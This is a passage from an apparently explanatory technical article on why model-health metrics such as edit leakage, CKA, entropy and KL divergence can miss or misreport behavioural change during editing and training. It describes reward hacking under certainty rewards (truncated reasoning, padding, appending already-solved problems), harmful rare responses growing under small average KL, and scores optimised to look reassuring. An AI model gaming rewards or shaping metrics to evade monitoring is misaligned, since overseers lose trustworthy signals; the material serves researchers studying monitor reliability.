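On Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's leakage grew over 2,000 CounterFact edits and often exceeded MEMIT's, even though AlphaEdit uses a constraint where MEMIT uses a penalty. MEMIT penalizes damage to stored responses again at every edit. AlphaEdit dropped that term on the assumption that the damage was zero, so only the general penalty on the size of the update limits the leakage.

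### How long the constraint lasted

Liu and colleagues made as many as 10,000 edits, one at a time, and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer became the model's most probable answer. This is stricter than the measure Fang and colleagues used. The versions of MEMIT and AlphaEdit in the Liu study both protect earlier edits.

| Model | Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
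|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| | AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| | BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | MEMIT | 97.0% | 85.3% | 0% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | BetaEdit | 98.0% | 90.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| | BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

AlphaEdit had broken down completely by 5,000 edits in two models but held up well in GPT-J, so the number of edits before failure depends heavily on the model.

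The number of separate updates probably matters more than the number of facts. The 2,000 facts in the AlphaEdit experiment were added in 20 updates of 100 facts each. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in 100 batches of the same size. After those edits were made with AlphaEdit, the model preferred the new answer in 66.8% of cases, compared with about 50% for a broken model on this looser measure. The entropy score had fallen to 490 by then, so this metric did eventually move, but long after the first 2,000 facts had changed.

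BetaEdit, the repair that Liu and colleagues propose, has two parts. It puts the penalty on stored responses back into the objective, on top of the projection:

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \lambda\,\|(W+\Delta P)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

It also treats the keys of edited facts as stored keys and recomputes $P$ from the longer list, typically every 1,000 edits. On Llama 3 after 5,000 CounterFact edits, removing either part brought the success rate to 0% and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to 10. With both parts, the success rate was 89% and the MMLU score was 59. The model collapsed when the weight $\lambda$ was 10 or less, and a value of 10,000 made new facts hard to insert.

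Protecting earlier edits should also protect what the model knew before any editing. Liu and colleagues prove that it reduces the total weight change, provided that the edits don't oppose one another. By the inequality above, a smaller total change lowers the upper bound on the leakage.

EvoEdit updates the projection after every batch by removing the directions that the new keys use. Lyu and colleagues found that after 2,000 edits, accuracy on the first 100 edited facts had fallen by 2%, compared with 53% under AlphaEdit's fixed projection. On the looser measure, EvoEdit still reached 98.3% after 10,000 edits.

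But each protected fact uses up some of the free directions. If a matrix takes keys of 14,336 entries, holding its responses to 14,336 independent keys exactly constant leaves no way to change it. If a method keeps protecting new facts, then eventually either no further edits are possible or new edits somewhat change the responses to protected keys, unless the new keys largely repeat old ones.

The kind of edit also affects whether it succeeds. The successful edits all attach to the name of the subject, which differs from fact to fact. Liu and colleagues instead attached edits to the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is". Success on Llama 3 then fell to 54.7% after 300 edits and to 0% after 2,000, even with protection for earlier edits, because many facts had similar keys and the edits interfered with one another. I expect a change in general conduct, such as a habit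 of exploiting faulty graders, to be harder to confine than a change of fact because it affects so many inputs, but none of the experiments tests this.

So if a constraint held when a team last checked, that is poor evidence that it still holds thousands of updates later. The team would have to keep the original responses and remeasure the leakage during training.

### Comparing activations with the original model's

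Leakage compares responses entry by entry. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2019, is a more common way to compare a changed model with its original. CKA compares the two models' activations, whereas KL divergence compares their outputs.

Engineers run both models on the same $n$ inputs and store the activations at a chosen layer as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. They subtract each column's average and compute

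$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The same number comes from comparing two tables, one per model, that record how similar the model's activations are for each pair of inputs. A value of 1 means the tables differ at most by a scale factor, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

Rotating the activations, reordering their entries or multiplying them all by a constant leaves CKA unchanged. This is useful for comparing networks that have no shared coordinates, but it is a drawback when one model is a modified copy of the other, because the later layers depend on the coordinates. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó et al., 2021) notes that such a transformation can leave a similarity score at 1 while task performance varies greatly.

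### False alarms: CKA falls and behavior stays the same

Csiszárik and colleagues also showed the reverse, that CKA can fall without a loss of accuracy. They inserted into a trained image classifier a linear layer that initially passed activations on unchanged. They then trained this layer to lower the CKA between its input and output while keeping the classifier's answers accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy stayed essentially the same. By this score, the edited classifier was less similar to the original than separately trained networks of the same type usually are to each other. Those networks had an average CKA of 0.92 after a linear layer had matched one to the other.

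Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, explain how this can happen. They prove that moving the activations of some inputs far enough in one direction pulls CKA down to a fixed limit, which is usually low. A single input is enough. If its activation has typical length at the start and moves ever further away, the limit is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{D}}{n-1}$$

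where $D$ is the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. With 10,000 inputs and $D = 25$, CKA approaches 0.0005, although 9,999 of the activations are exactly where they were.

The network's output need not change if the activations move only within the null space of the next layer's weights. AlphaEdit does the reverse, changing weights along directions that the stored activations barely use.

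Davari and colleagues also used optimization to set CKA to high or low values with little effect on the networks' behavior. The low values are false alarms. The high values show that optimization pressure can produce a reassuring score, but they aren't cases where CKA failed to detect a change in behavior, because behavior hardly changed.

### Missed changes: behavior changes and CKA stays high

If two models give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference. A change in behavior therefore nearly always changes some activations, but this may have almost no effect on CKA. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) notes that models with similar outputs can also have dissimilar activations.

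Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured this on the language model BERT. They split the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and deleted them one by one, starting with those along which the activations vary least. CKA failed to detect changes outside the top ten or so components. In the last layer, they had to delete 97% of the components before CKA showed a larger difference than between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. By then, a probe's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of a sentence had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

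The formula for CKA accounts for this. If the activations have variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ along their components and only the first $m$ components remain, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_m^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots}}$$

CKA can be even less sensitive to low-variance directions than the average squared norm is, because it squares the variances. For example, if activations have two components with variances 100 and 1, deleting the second lowers the average squared norm by about 1% but leaves CKA at 0.99995.

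Ding and colleagues chose a wide band because two separately trained networks differ a lot. Engineers who compare a model with its own fine-tuned version could set a narrower one and detect the deletions earlier, but with more false alarms. Other scores have a similar tradeoff. One called PWCCA detected the deletions much sooner, when the probe's accuracy was still 75%. But it also gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random starts than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

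Deleting components is an artificial change, but ordinary training can have the same effect, according to a 2021 study by Seyed Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues that Csiszárik and colleagues cite. As networks learned new tasks one after another, CKA remained constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped sharply. Of the CKA results here, this is the closest to a health metric staying normal while training changes behavior.

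CKA can also be high because engineers use too few inputs. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two unrelated sets of random activations, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers, and obtained a CKA of 0.976. Random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so both similarity tables have large values on the diagonal and little elsewhere, which makes them look alike. For $n$ random samples with $d$ dimensions, CKA is roughly $d/(d+n)$, which here is $8192/8392$, or 0.976. A corrected estimator that leaves out the diagonal reduced the CKA to 0.001.

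The correction doesn't solve the problem for real language models. Tang and colleagues compared seven base models, none derived from another, and found corrected scores between 0.61 and 0.80. Giving the models random weights lowered the average from 0.69 to 0.46, so training seems to make unrelated models more alike.

They then added each model's instruction-tuned version and compared all 14 models at one layer. Qwen3-1.7B had a corrected score of 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B. A band wide enough to allow this model's ordinary instruction tuning would therefore also allow replacing it with Qwen2.5-7B.

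## Reinforcement learning that rewards a model's own certainty

Some reinforcement learning uses a model's internal metric as the reward, usually a measure of certainty such as low entropy. This deliberately changes the metric, whereas knowledge editing tries to keep the model's internal responses the same. This training can raise accuracy at first, but if it continues, certainty often keeps rising while accuracy falls, and the metric ends up far outside its original range.

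### Why developers reward certainty

To train a model on math or code, developers normally need a way to check each answer, such as a known solution or a set of tests. These take a lot of work to write, and many tasks have no such check. A certainty reward needs only the probabilities that the model already computes.

Language models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar tasks, and high confidence often goes with being correct, according to *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025). If so, the more certain of several attempts at a problem will be right more often, and rewarding certainty should raise accuracy by making such attempts more probable. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), stresses that low entropy is not the same as a high probability of being correct. If most attempts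 at a problem share the same mistake, a certainty reward can reinforce it.

Two methods from 2025 put the idea into practice. RENT, which Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, introduced, rewards an answer of $T$ tokens for low average entropy:

$$R = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Intuitor, the method of Zhao and colleagues, rewards "self-certainty". For each token, this is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution $U$ over the $V$ tokens of the vocabulary to the model's distribution $p$:

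$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p) = -\log V - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} \log p_i$$

The reward is the average self-certainty over all tokens of the answer. Entropy also measures distance from the uniform distribution, but in the other direction, since $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, U) = \log V - H(p)$. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends heavily on how improbable the model makes tokens that it will almost never choose. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, changing the probabilities from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.98, 0.0199, 0.0001) lowers the entropy only from 0.11 to 0.10 nats but raises self-certainty from 1.98 to 3.28.

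Both methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

A positive weight makes an attempt more probable. Normally $r_i$ indicates whether the answer is correct. RENT and Intuitor use the certainty score as $r_i$ instead and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

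### The early gains

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared RENT with a reward that only checks whether the model puts its answer in the required format. Many models lose points on benchmarks through bad formatting, so some of the gain from any training might come from fixing that. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
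| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MATH500 (competition math) | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| AMC (high-school contest) | 42.3% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2024 (harder contest) | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

On the harder benchmarks, RENT clearly did more than fix the format. Training with random rewards reached only 15.6% on AIME, so the certainty score itself must have contributed. However, on every benchmark except GSM8K, the model trained on the test questions, though without seeing the answers. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gain there is about five more problems solved per attempt at the whole set. On GSM8K, which has separate training questions, RENT did no better than the format reward for this model. But it raised the weaker Mistral 7B from 38.1% to 49.2%, compared with 39.3% for the format reward.

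Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor on 7,500 math problems. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, nearly as high as the 63.6% it reached when they rewarded correct answers instead. After 10 of the 58 training steps, the Intuitor model already scored 61.8%, slightly more than at the end. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems unrelated to the training data, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while rewarding correct math answers left it at 8.5%.

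### What longer training did

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained for longer, and on code, in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason at length from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The training set had 6,753 programming problems. Each step used 64 problems, with 16 attempts per problem and at most 8,192 tokens per attempt, so one pass through the set took about 105 steps. The main runs had no KL penalty.

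They compared four certainty rewards, each averaged over the tokens of an answer, with a reward for passing tests. They measured accuracy on a version of LiveCodeBench, averaging over four attempts at each problem.

| Reward | Score for each token | Peak accuracy | Last reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | KL divergence from uniform | 15.2% (step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) |
| Token entropy | Negative entropy | 16.6% (step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) |
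| Trajectory entropy | Log-probability of the chosen token | 15.1% (step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) |
| Probability disparity | Top probability minus the second | 15.0% (step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) |
| Passing tests | None | | 15.4% (step 100) |

The 16.6% peak is weak evidence that certainty is a better reward than test results. It exceeds the test-based result by about three of the benchmark's 279 problems, and picking the best moment of a run favors runs that fluctuate. In a later comparison that allowed training answers of up to about 16,000 tokens, a random reward reached 15.2%, compared with 14.5% for the best certainty reward and 18.5% for the test-based one.

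The model's answers changed much more than its accuracy did:

| Reading | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Test-based reward, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

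Trajectory entropy is the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model generated. A fall from 1.05 to 0.10 means the geometric mean probability of those tokens rose from about 35% to 90%.

The decline wasn't specific to one dataset. It also occurred, though later, when Jin and colleagues trained the model directly on the 279 test problems, much as RENT does. Answers collapsed at around step 70, and accuracy under the self-certainty reward dropped from 16% to 10%.

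### How cutting the reasoning raises certainty

None of the four rewards directly favors short answers, because each is an average over tokens. But a model can raise the average by leaving out the tokens it is least certain about. Many of these are probably in the reasoning, where there are often several plausible ways to continue. Once the model has settled on an approach, much of the code follows predictable syntax.

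Suppose an answer has 6,700 tokens of reasoning with an average entropy of 1.1 and 300 tokens of code with an average entropy of 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they give a realistic overall average:

$$\frac{6700 \times 1.1 + 300 \times 0.2}{7000} \approx 1.06$$

Cutting the reasoning to 600 tokens lowers the average to 0.80, and removing it lowers the average to 0.2, even if the model becomes no more certain about any token of the code.

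GRPO then makes the change self-reinforcing. It compares attempts only with one another, so if the shorter attempts in a group are more certain, they get positive weights and short answers become more common. In the next group, the most certain attempts are again above average. The process doesn't stop at any particular level of certainty, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences that remain when all the attempts are nearly certain. Training also sharpens the individual distributions, since it raises the probability of tokens the model has already chosen.

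Averaging can also reward padding. Adding 6,000 repetitive tokens with an entropy of 0.01 to the 900-token answer in the example would lower its average entropy from 0.80 to 0.11. Something like this seems to have happened in three of the four default runs, those with the token entropy, trajectory entropy and probability disparity rewards. Jin and colleagues report in their appendix that answers in these runs grew to between 8,000 and 8,180 tokens, almost the maximum, with entropy close to zero. In their main results, however, they describe short answers at step 100 under every certainty reward, and they don't reconcile the two accounts. The three long-answer runs kept an accuracy of 13% to 14%, while accuracy fell to 9.3% in the self-certainty run, whose answers shrank to about 600 tokens.

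### Which readings gave warning

All of these runs would have appeared to improve steadily on a dashboard where higher certainty counts as better. An alert with both upper and lower limits on entropy would have gone off, because entropy fell far below its starting value whether the answers became short or long.

Engineers would still have to allow for the changes that successful training causes. The most accurate test-based run, which used each batch of answers for three rounds of updates, reached 17.7% accuracy with a trajectory entropy of 0.66. A lower limit of 0.5 on entropy would have passed both this run and the default test-based run, and flagged all four certainty rewards by step 100. Without these results, a team that set its band from the original model alone might well have chosen a limit of 0.8 and stopped the most accurate run.

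Answer length is a less reliable warning sign. The best test-based run shortened its answers by half, to about 3,600 tokens, so a normal range wide enough to allow this would probably also allow an increase from 7,300 to 8,100. The other readings in the table changed clearly in the short-answer runs, where reasoning words fell by more than half and repetition rose at least seventeenfold.

The model trained with the probability disparity reward also got worse at unrelated tasks. At step 80, it solved 76.7% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 attempts, but by step 105 it solved only 60.0%. Over the same period, the test-based model's average accuracy on these problems stayed at around 28%.

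The gap in certainty between right and wrong answers is the warning most directly tied to what the metric means. At step 105, the certainty-trained models had become more certain of both right and wrong answers, and the two distributions overlapped more than they did after test-based training. A high score was therefore a weaker sign that an answer was right. However, a team can measure this gap only if it knows which answers are right, and certainty rewards are attractive because they can be used when nobody can check the answers.

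Detecting the problem early would have helped, because later checkpoints from the self-certainty run recovered less. Jin and colleagues trained checkpoints from that run for 40 more steps with the test-based reward. The step-50 checkpoint reached 15.1%, about as good as test-based training from the start, but those from steps 80 and 105 reached only 12.5% and 12.0%. The other three rewards did less lasting damage. Step-105 checkpoints from those runs reached between 13.9% and 14.8%, though the one trained on trajectory entropy then fell back to 12.9%.

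Very low entropy did not always mean a worse model. With Qwen3-4B, entropy again fell toward zero under certainty rewards, yet self-certainty training scored 41.5% on the same benchmark, compared with 34.6% for the test-based reward. The two scored level on a newer set of programming problems, and the test-based reward was slightly ahead on AIME. The code-specialized Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was more like the small model, scoring 17.1% with the best certainty reward and 22.1% with the test-based one. Engineers could have used an entropy alarm to detect that training had changed each model a great deal, but not to judge whether the change was good.

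### Does it help to use certainty only as a weight?

Zhao and colleagues report that Intuitor trains stably, and they attribute this to how certainty enters the update. When they instead optimized self-certainty directly, using its negative as the loss, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. The gradient of this loss passes through the model's probabilities, so training can sharpen every distribution regardless of the text. With GRPO, which uses the score only to set how strongly to reinforce each attempt, accuracy stayed near its peak.

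Jin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Intuitor, used certainty as a weight in the same way and still saw collapse. This weighting therefore isn't enough to prevent collapse, though it may delay it.

Run length probably explains part of the disagreement. Most of the Intuitor runs lasted 50 to 117 steps. The self-certainty run on code peaked at around step 50, so it would have looked like a success if it had been stopped there. Steps in the two studies aren't strictly comparable, because batch sizes and learning rates differed.

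The starting models differed too. Zhao and colleagues mostly used base models that had not learned to follow instructions, and the smallest often produced repetitive nonsense at first. A certainty reward can improve such a model by teaching it to write coherent answers. The model that Jin and colleagues trained could already reason over thousands of tokens, so it had much more ability that training could damage. Zhao and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which slowed the collapse but did not prevent it in the tests on code.

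Intuitor's stability also depended on the learning rate and on which model computed the certainty scores. With Qwen2.5-7B, a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ led to a short climb and then a decline, which a rate of $1 \times 10^{-6}$ avoided. When a frozen copy of the original model computed the scores, the trained model learned by about step 100 to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised the score, and accuracy collapsed. Using scores from the current model avoided this failure, but Jin and colleagues also did that, so this precaution isn't enough either.

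The studies' results conflict on which reward is safer. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for two passes over the math problems, performance declined steadily and answers grew longer with the entropy reward, while performance stayed near its peak with the self-certainty reward. In the runs on code, self-certainty ended lowest of the four. Intuitor's certainty scores separated right from wrong answers on MATH500 better than those of a model trained on correct answers, but on LiveCodeBench certainty training made the separation worse. A certainty reward that was stable on one model and task may not be stable on another.

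### Wrong answers that became more certain than right ones

A model's certainty can become a misleading sign of correctness even when training doesn't reward certainty. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum for Reasoning*, studied training on math problems with a reward only for correct answers. They tracked entropy at "critical tokens", the 5% to 10% of tokens that were both among the most uncertain in an answer and noticeably changed by training. Average entropy at these tokens started at about 1.6 for right and wrong answers alike. It fell for both during training, but it fell faster for wrong answers and ended lower, so the model became more certain at these tokens in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

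This matters for any monitor that treats low entropy as a sign of health, because at critical tokens low entropy had become a bad sign. Low entropy may still be a good sign when averaged over whole answers. In the experiments on code, the model trained on tests remained more certain of its right answers, on average, than of its wrong ones. The results may differ because an average over a whole answer can hide what happens at so few tokens, or because the models and tasks were different.

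Chen and colleagues responded by rewarding higher entropy at critical tokens in wrong attempts, with a penalty when it drops below 0.3. In right attempts, their method rewards confidence in the chosen tokens. The method depends on a checker to determine whether to reward more or less certainty in each attempt. Another term measures how much the reasoning affects the answer. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the full method averaged 55.4% over five math benchmarks, compared with 51.7% without the penalty and 44.1% with the correctness reward alone.

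### Changing uncertainty while the answer stays the same

In all these experiments, the answers changed along with the certainty, but fine-tuning can also change a model's certainty without changing its preferred answer. On a question with six options, a model might give its preferred option a probability of 0.95 and each of the others 0.01, for an entropy of 0.28 nats. If those probabilities became 0.18 and 0.164, the model would still prefer the same option, but the entropy would rise to 1.79 nats, almost the maximum.

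Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Uncertainty is Fragile* that fine-tuning can shift the uncertainty of Qwen2-7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi-34B. They measured uncertainty from the probabilities of the answer options, not from doubts the model expressed in words. On selected inputs, uncertainty rose in 97% to 100% of test cases, and they report that the preferred answers stayed the same. On other inputs, accuracy stayed close to the original models'.

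The test counted any increase in uncertainty as a success, however small, so the percentages don't show how much uncertainty changed. If fine-tuning had no consistent effect, about half the cases might still show an increase by chance. The effect on medical exam questions was therefore weak in Mistral 7B, where uncertainty rose in 57% of cases, but strong in the other three models. Zeng and colleagues also tested only increases, which would cause false alarms in a monitor that flags high entropy. They did not test whether fine-tuning could make uncertain answers look certain.

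## Limits on average divergence from the original model

Certainty rewards push a metric away from its normal range, but developers who train a model on human feedback usually penalize KL divergence to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original model's. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare response becomes millions of times more likely.

### Why a small value looks reassuring

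In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's responses during training. These scores are least reliable on text unlike the responses people compared, so a language model that drifts far enough can earn high scores for nonsense. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 used a KL penalty to limit this drift.

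Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, explains how engineers estimate the divergence. They sample $n$ responses $y_i$ from the trained model, compute each one's log-probability under both models, and average the differences:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log \pi(y_i) - \log \pi_0(y_i)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_0$ is the original. The first RLHF system for language models adjusted the penalty's weight automatically to keep the divergence near a target. Engineers also monitor the divergence during training, because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, while a small one suggests that the model is still close to the original.

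Average divergence from the original model is calculated from the model's outputs rather than its activations, but it has the same weakness as the other health metrics because it reduces every change in the model to one average over prompts and responses.

### What a rare response costs

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response with probability one in a billion. Training raises that to one in a hundred and scales all other responses down in proportion. The divergence has two terms:

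$$0.01 \times \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} = 0.01 \times 16.12 = 0.161$$

$$0.99 \times \log\frac{0.99}{1-10^{-9}} = 0.99 \times (-0.01005) = -0.010$$

The total is 0.15 nats. The harmful response is now ten million times more likely, but its log-ratio of 16.12 has a weight of only 1% in the average. Swapping the two models in the formula would give 0.01 nats.

The sampled estimate can miss even this. A batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of not including the harmful one, in which case the estimate is −0.01.

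A limit on KL divergence restricts how common a rare behavior can become. If a behavior originally appeared in one in a billion responses, a limit of 0.15 nats prevents it from appearing in much more than 1% of responses. A limit of 10 nats would allow it in about half of responses, and a limit of 20 nats in 97%.

Changing behavior only on rare prompts raises the average divergence even less. If the model always gives the one-in-a-billion response, but only to one prompt in 10,000, the divergence is 20.7 nats on those prompts and 0.002 nats averaged over all prompts.

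### An agent that spent its budget on silence

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested budgets of 10 and 20 nats in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's replies and served as the original model. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's design prevented it from exceeding the budget.

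The agents learned to write empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence was a safe strategy. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once the conversation contained a few empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them and staying silent added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, chose the original model's conversations over those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and over those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

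Spread over 256 tokens, these budgets average only 0.04 and 0.08 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues also tested longer conversations with the same total budgets, which lowered the average per token. Empty messages remained about as frequent under the smaller budget and became more frequent under the larger one. They therefore recommend that developers consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

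### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when a KL penalty can protect against a faulty reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward $U$ as true utility $V$ plus an error $X$:

$$U = V + X$$

The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

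$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

For example, suppose $\Pr(X > x) = 1/x^3$ for $x \ge 1$. A value above 10 is then eight times rarer than one above 5. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is light-tailed, a value above 10 is about $4 \times 10^{16}$ times rarer than one above 5.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original model and has a finite average, then for any reward level and any positive limit on KL divergence, some trained model has an average proxy reward above that level and a KL divergence below that limit. They pick a high reward threshold and make responses above it more likely, without changing the relative probabilities of responses on the same side of it. The table shows this construction for a proxy reward with the $1/x^3$ tail.

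| Reward threshold | Original chance of exceeding it | New chance | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-2}$ | 15 | 0.15 |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 150 | 0.003 |
| $10^9$ | $10^{-27}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 1,500 | 0.00005 |

The first row uses the probabilities from the harmful response above. Further down, the log-ratio triples from 16 to 48, but the responses become 10,000 times less frequent, so the divergence shrinks while the reward grows.

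If utility is light-tailed, a second theorem shows that its average returns to the original model's level as the divergence approaches zero. The proxy reward can then rise without limit while utility gains nothing. The paper's term for this is catastrophic Goodhart. A heavier penalty on divergence doesn't help, because these models diverge so little that they incur almost none of it.

Like the dimension count, the theorems don't show that training would find such a model. The original model would practically never sample a response with a probability of $10^{-27}$, so reinforcement learning couldn't reinforce it unless earlier steps had made it more likely. Kwa and colleagues think that, under an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, possibly along with utility. They are more worried about a fixed cap on divergence, where making the errors more extreme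 may raise reward more than improving the responses would.

### When the penalty works

The outcome is much better if utility and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other. As Lambert explains, the best policy under a penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{U/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Since $U = V + X$,

$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta} \times e^{X/\beta}$$

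If $X$ and $V$ are independent, the second factor selects for large errors without affecting the distribution of utility, so utility rises as much as it would if the reward had no error. Suppose both are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. With $\beta = 1$, utility and error each rise by 1, and the model diverges from the original by 1 nat. With $\beta = 0.5$, each rises by 2, and the divergence is 4 nats. At any $\beta$, half of the proxy gain in this example is a gain in utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises utility without limit.

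Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show how large a budget can be useful. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and developers have $M$ comparisons between responses. A fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With a budget of $K$ nats, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

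Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons spread over 1,000 prompts. If comparisons for one prompt give no information about the others, $p$ is 0.001 and the second limit is 6.4 nats. Drift beyond that limit can raise the proxy reward but not the upper bound on the true gain.

### Which case describes current practice

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. The distribution of the first model's scores on random tokens looked roughly bell-shaped, as did that of Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The shape of Starling's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of divergence from the original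 model, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

So these reward models don't appear to be in the catastrophic case. But two models are a small sample, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. A light-tailed reward also suggests that the errors are light-tailed, but doesn't prove it.

Current practice doesn't fit the good case either, because errors and utility are probably not independent. In earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, true reward rose with KL divergence and then fell, which the theorem for independent, light-tailed errors rules out. Kwa and colleagues suspect that responses with large errors also tend to have features people dislike. Even if errors average zero at every level of utility, mediocre responses can get nearly all the highest scores if only they have large errors.

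The penalty is still useful. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The original model scored 16.4 on the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.2, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.8. But in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, and it gave no more true reward at a given divergence than training without it.

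Much recent training on math and code rewards a model for passing a check. Such a reward is bounded, so it can't be heavy-tailed. If the reward is between 0 and 1, exploiting a flaw in 1% of responses can add at most 0.01 to the average. Lambert reports that several 2026 training recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty.

### A few tokens and one direction per matrix

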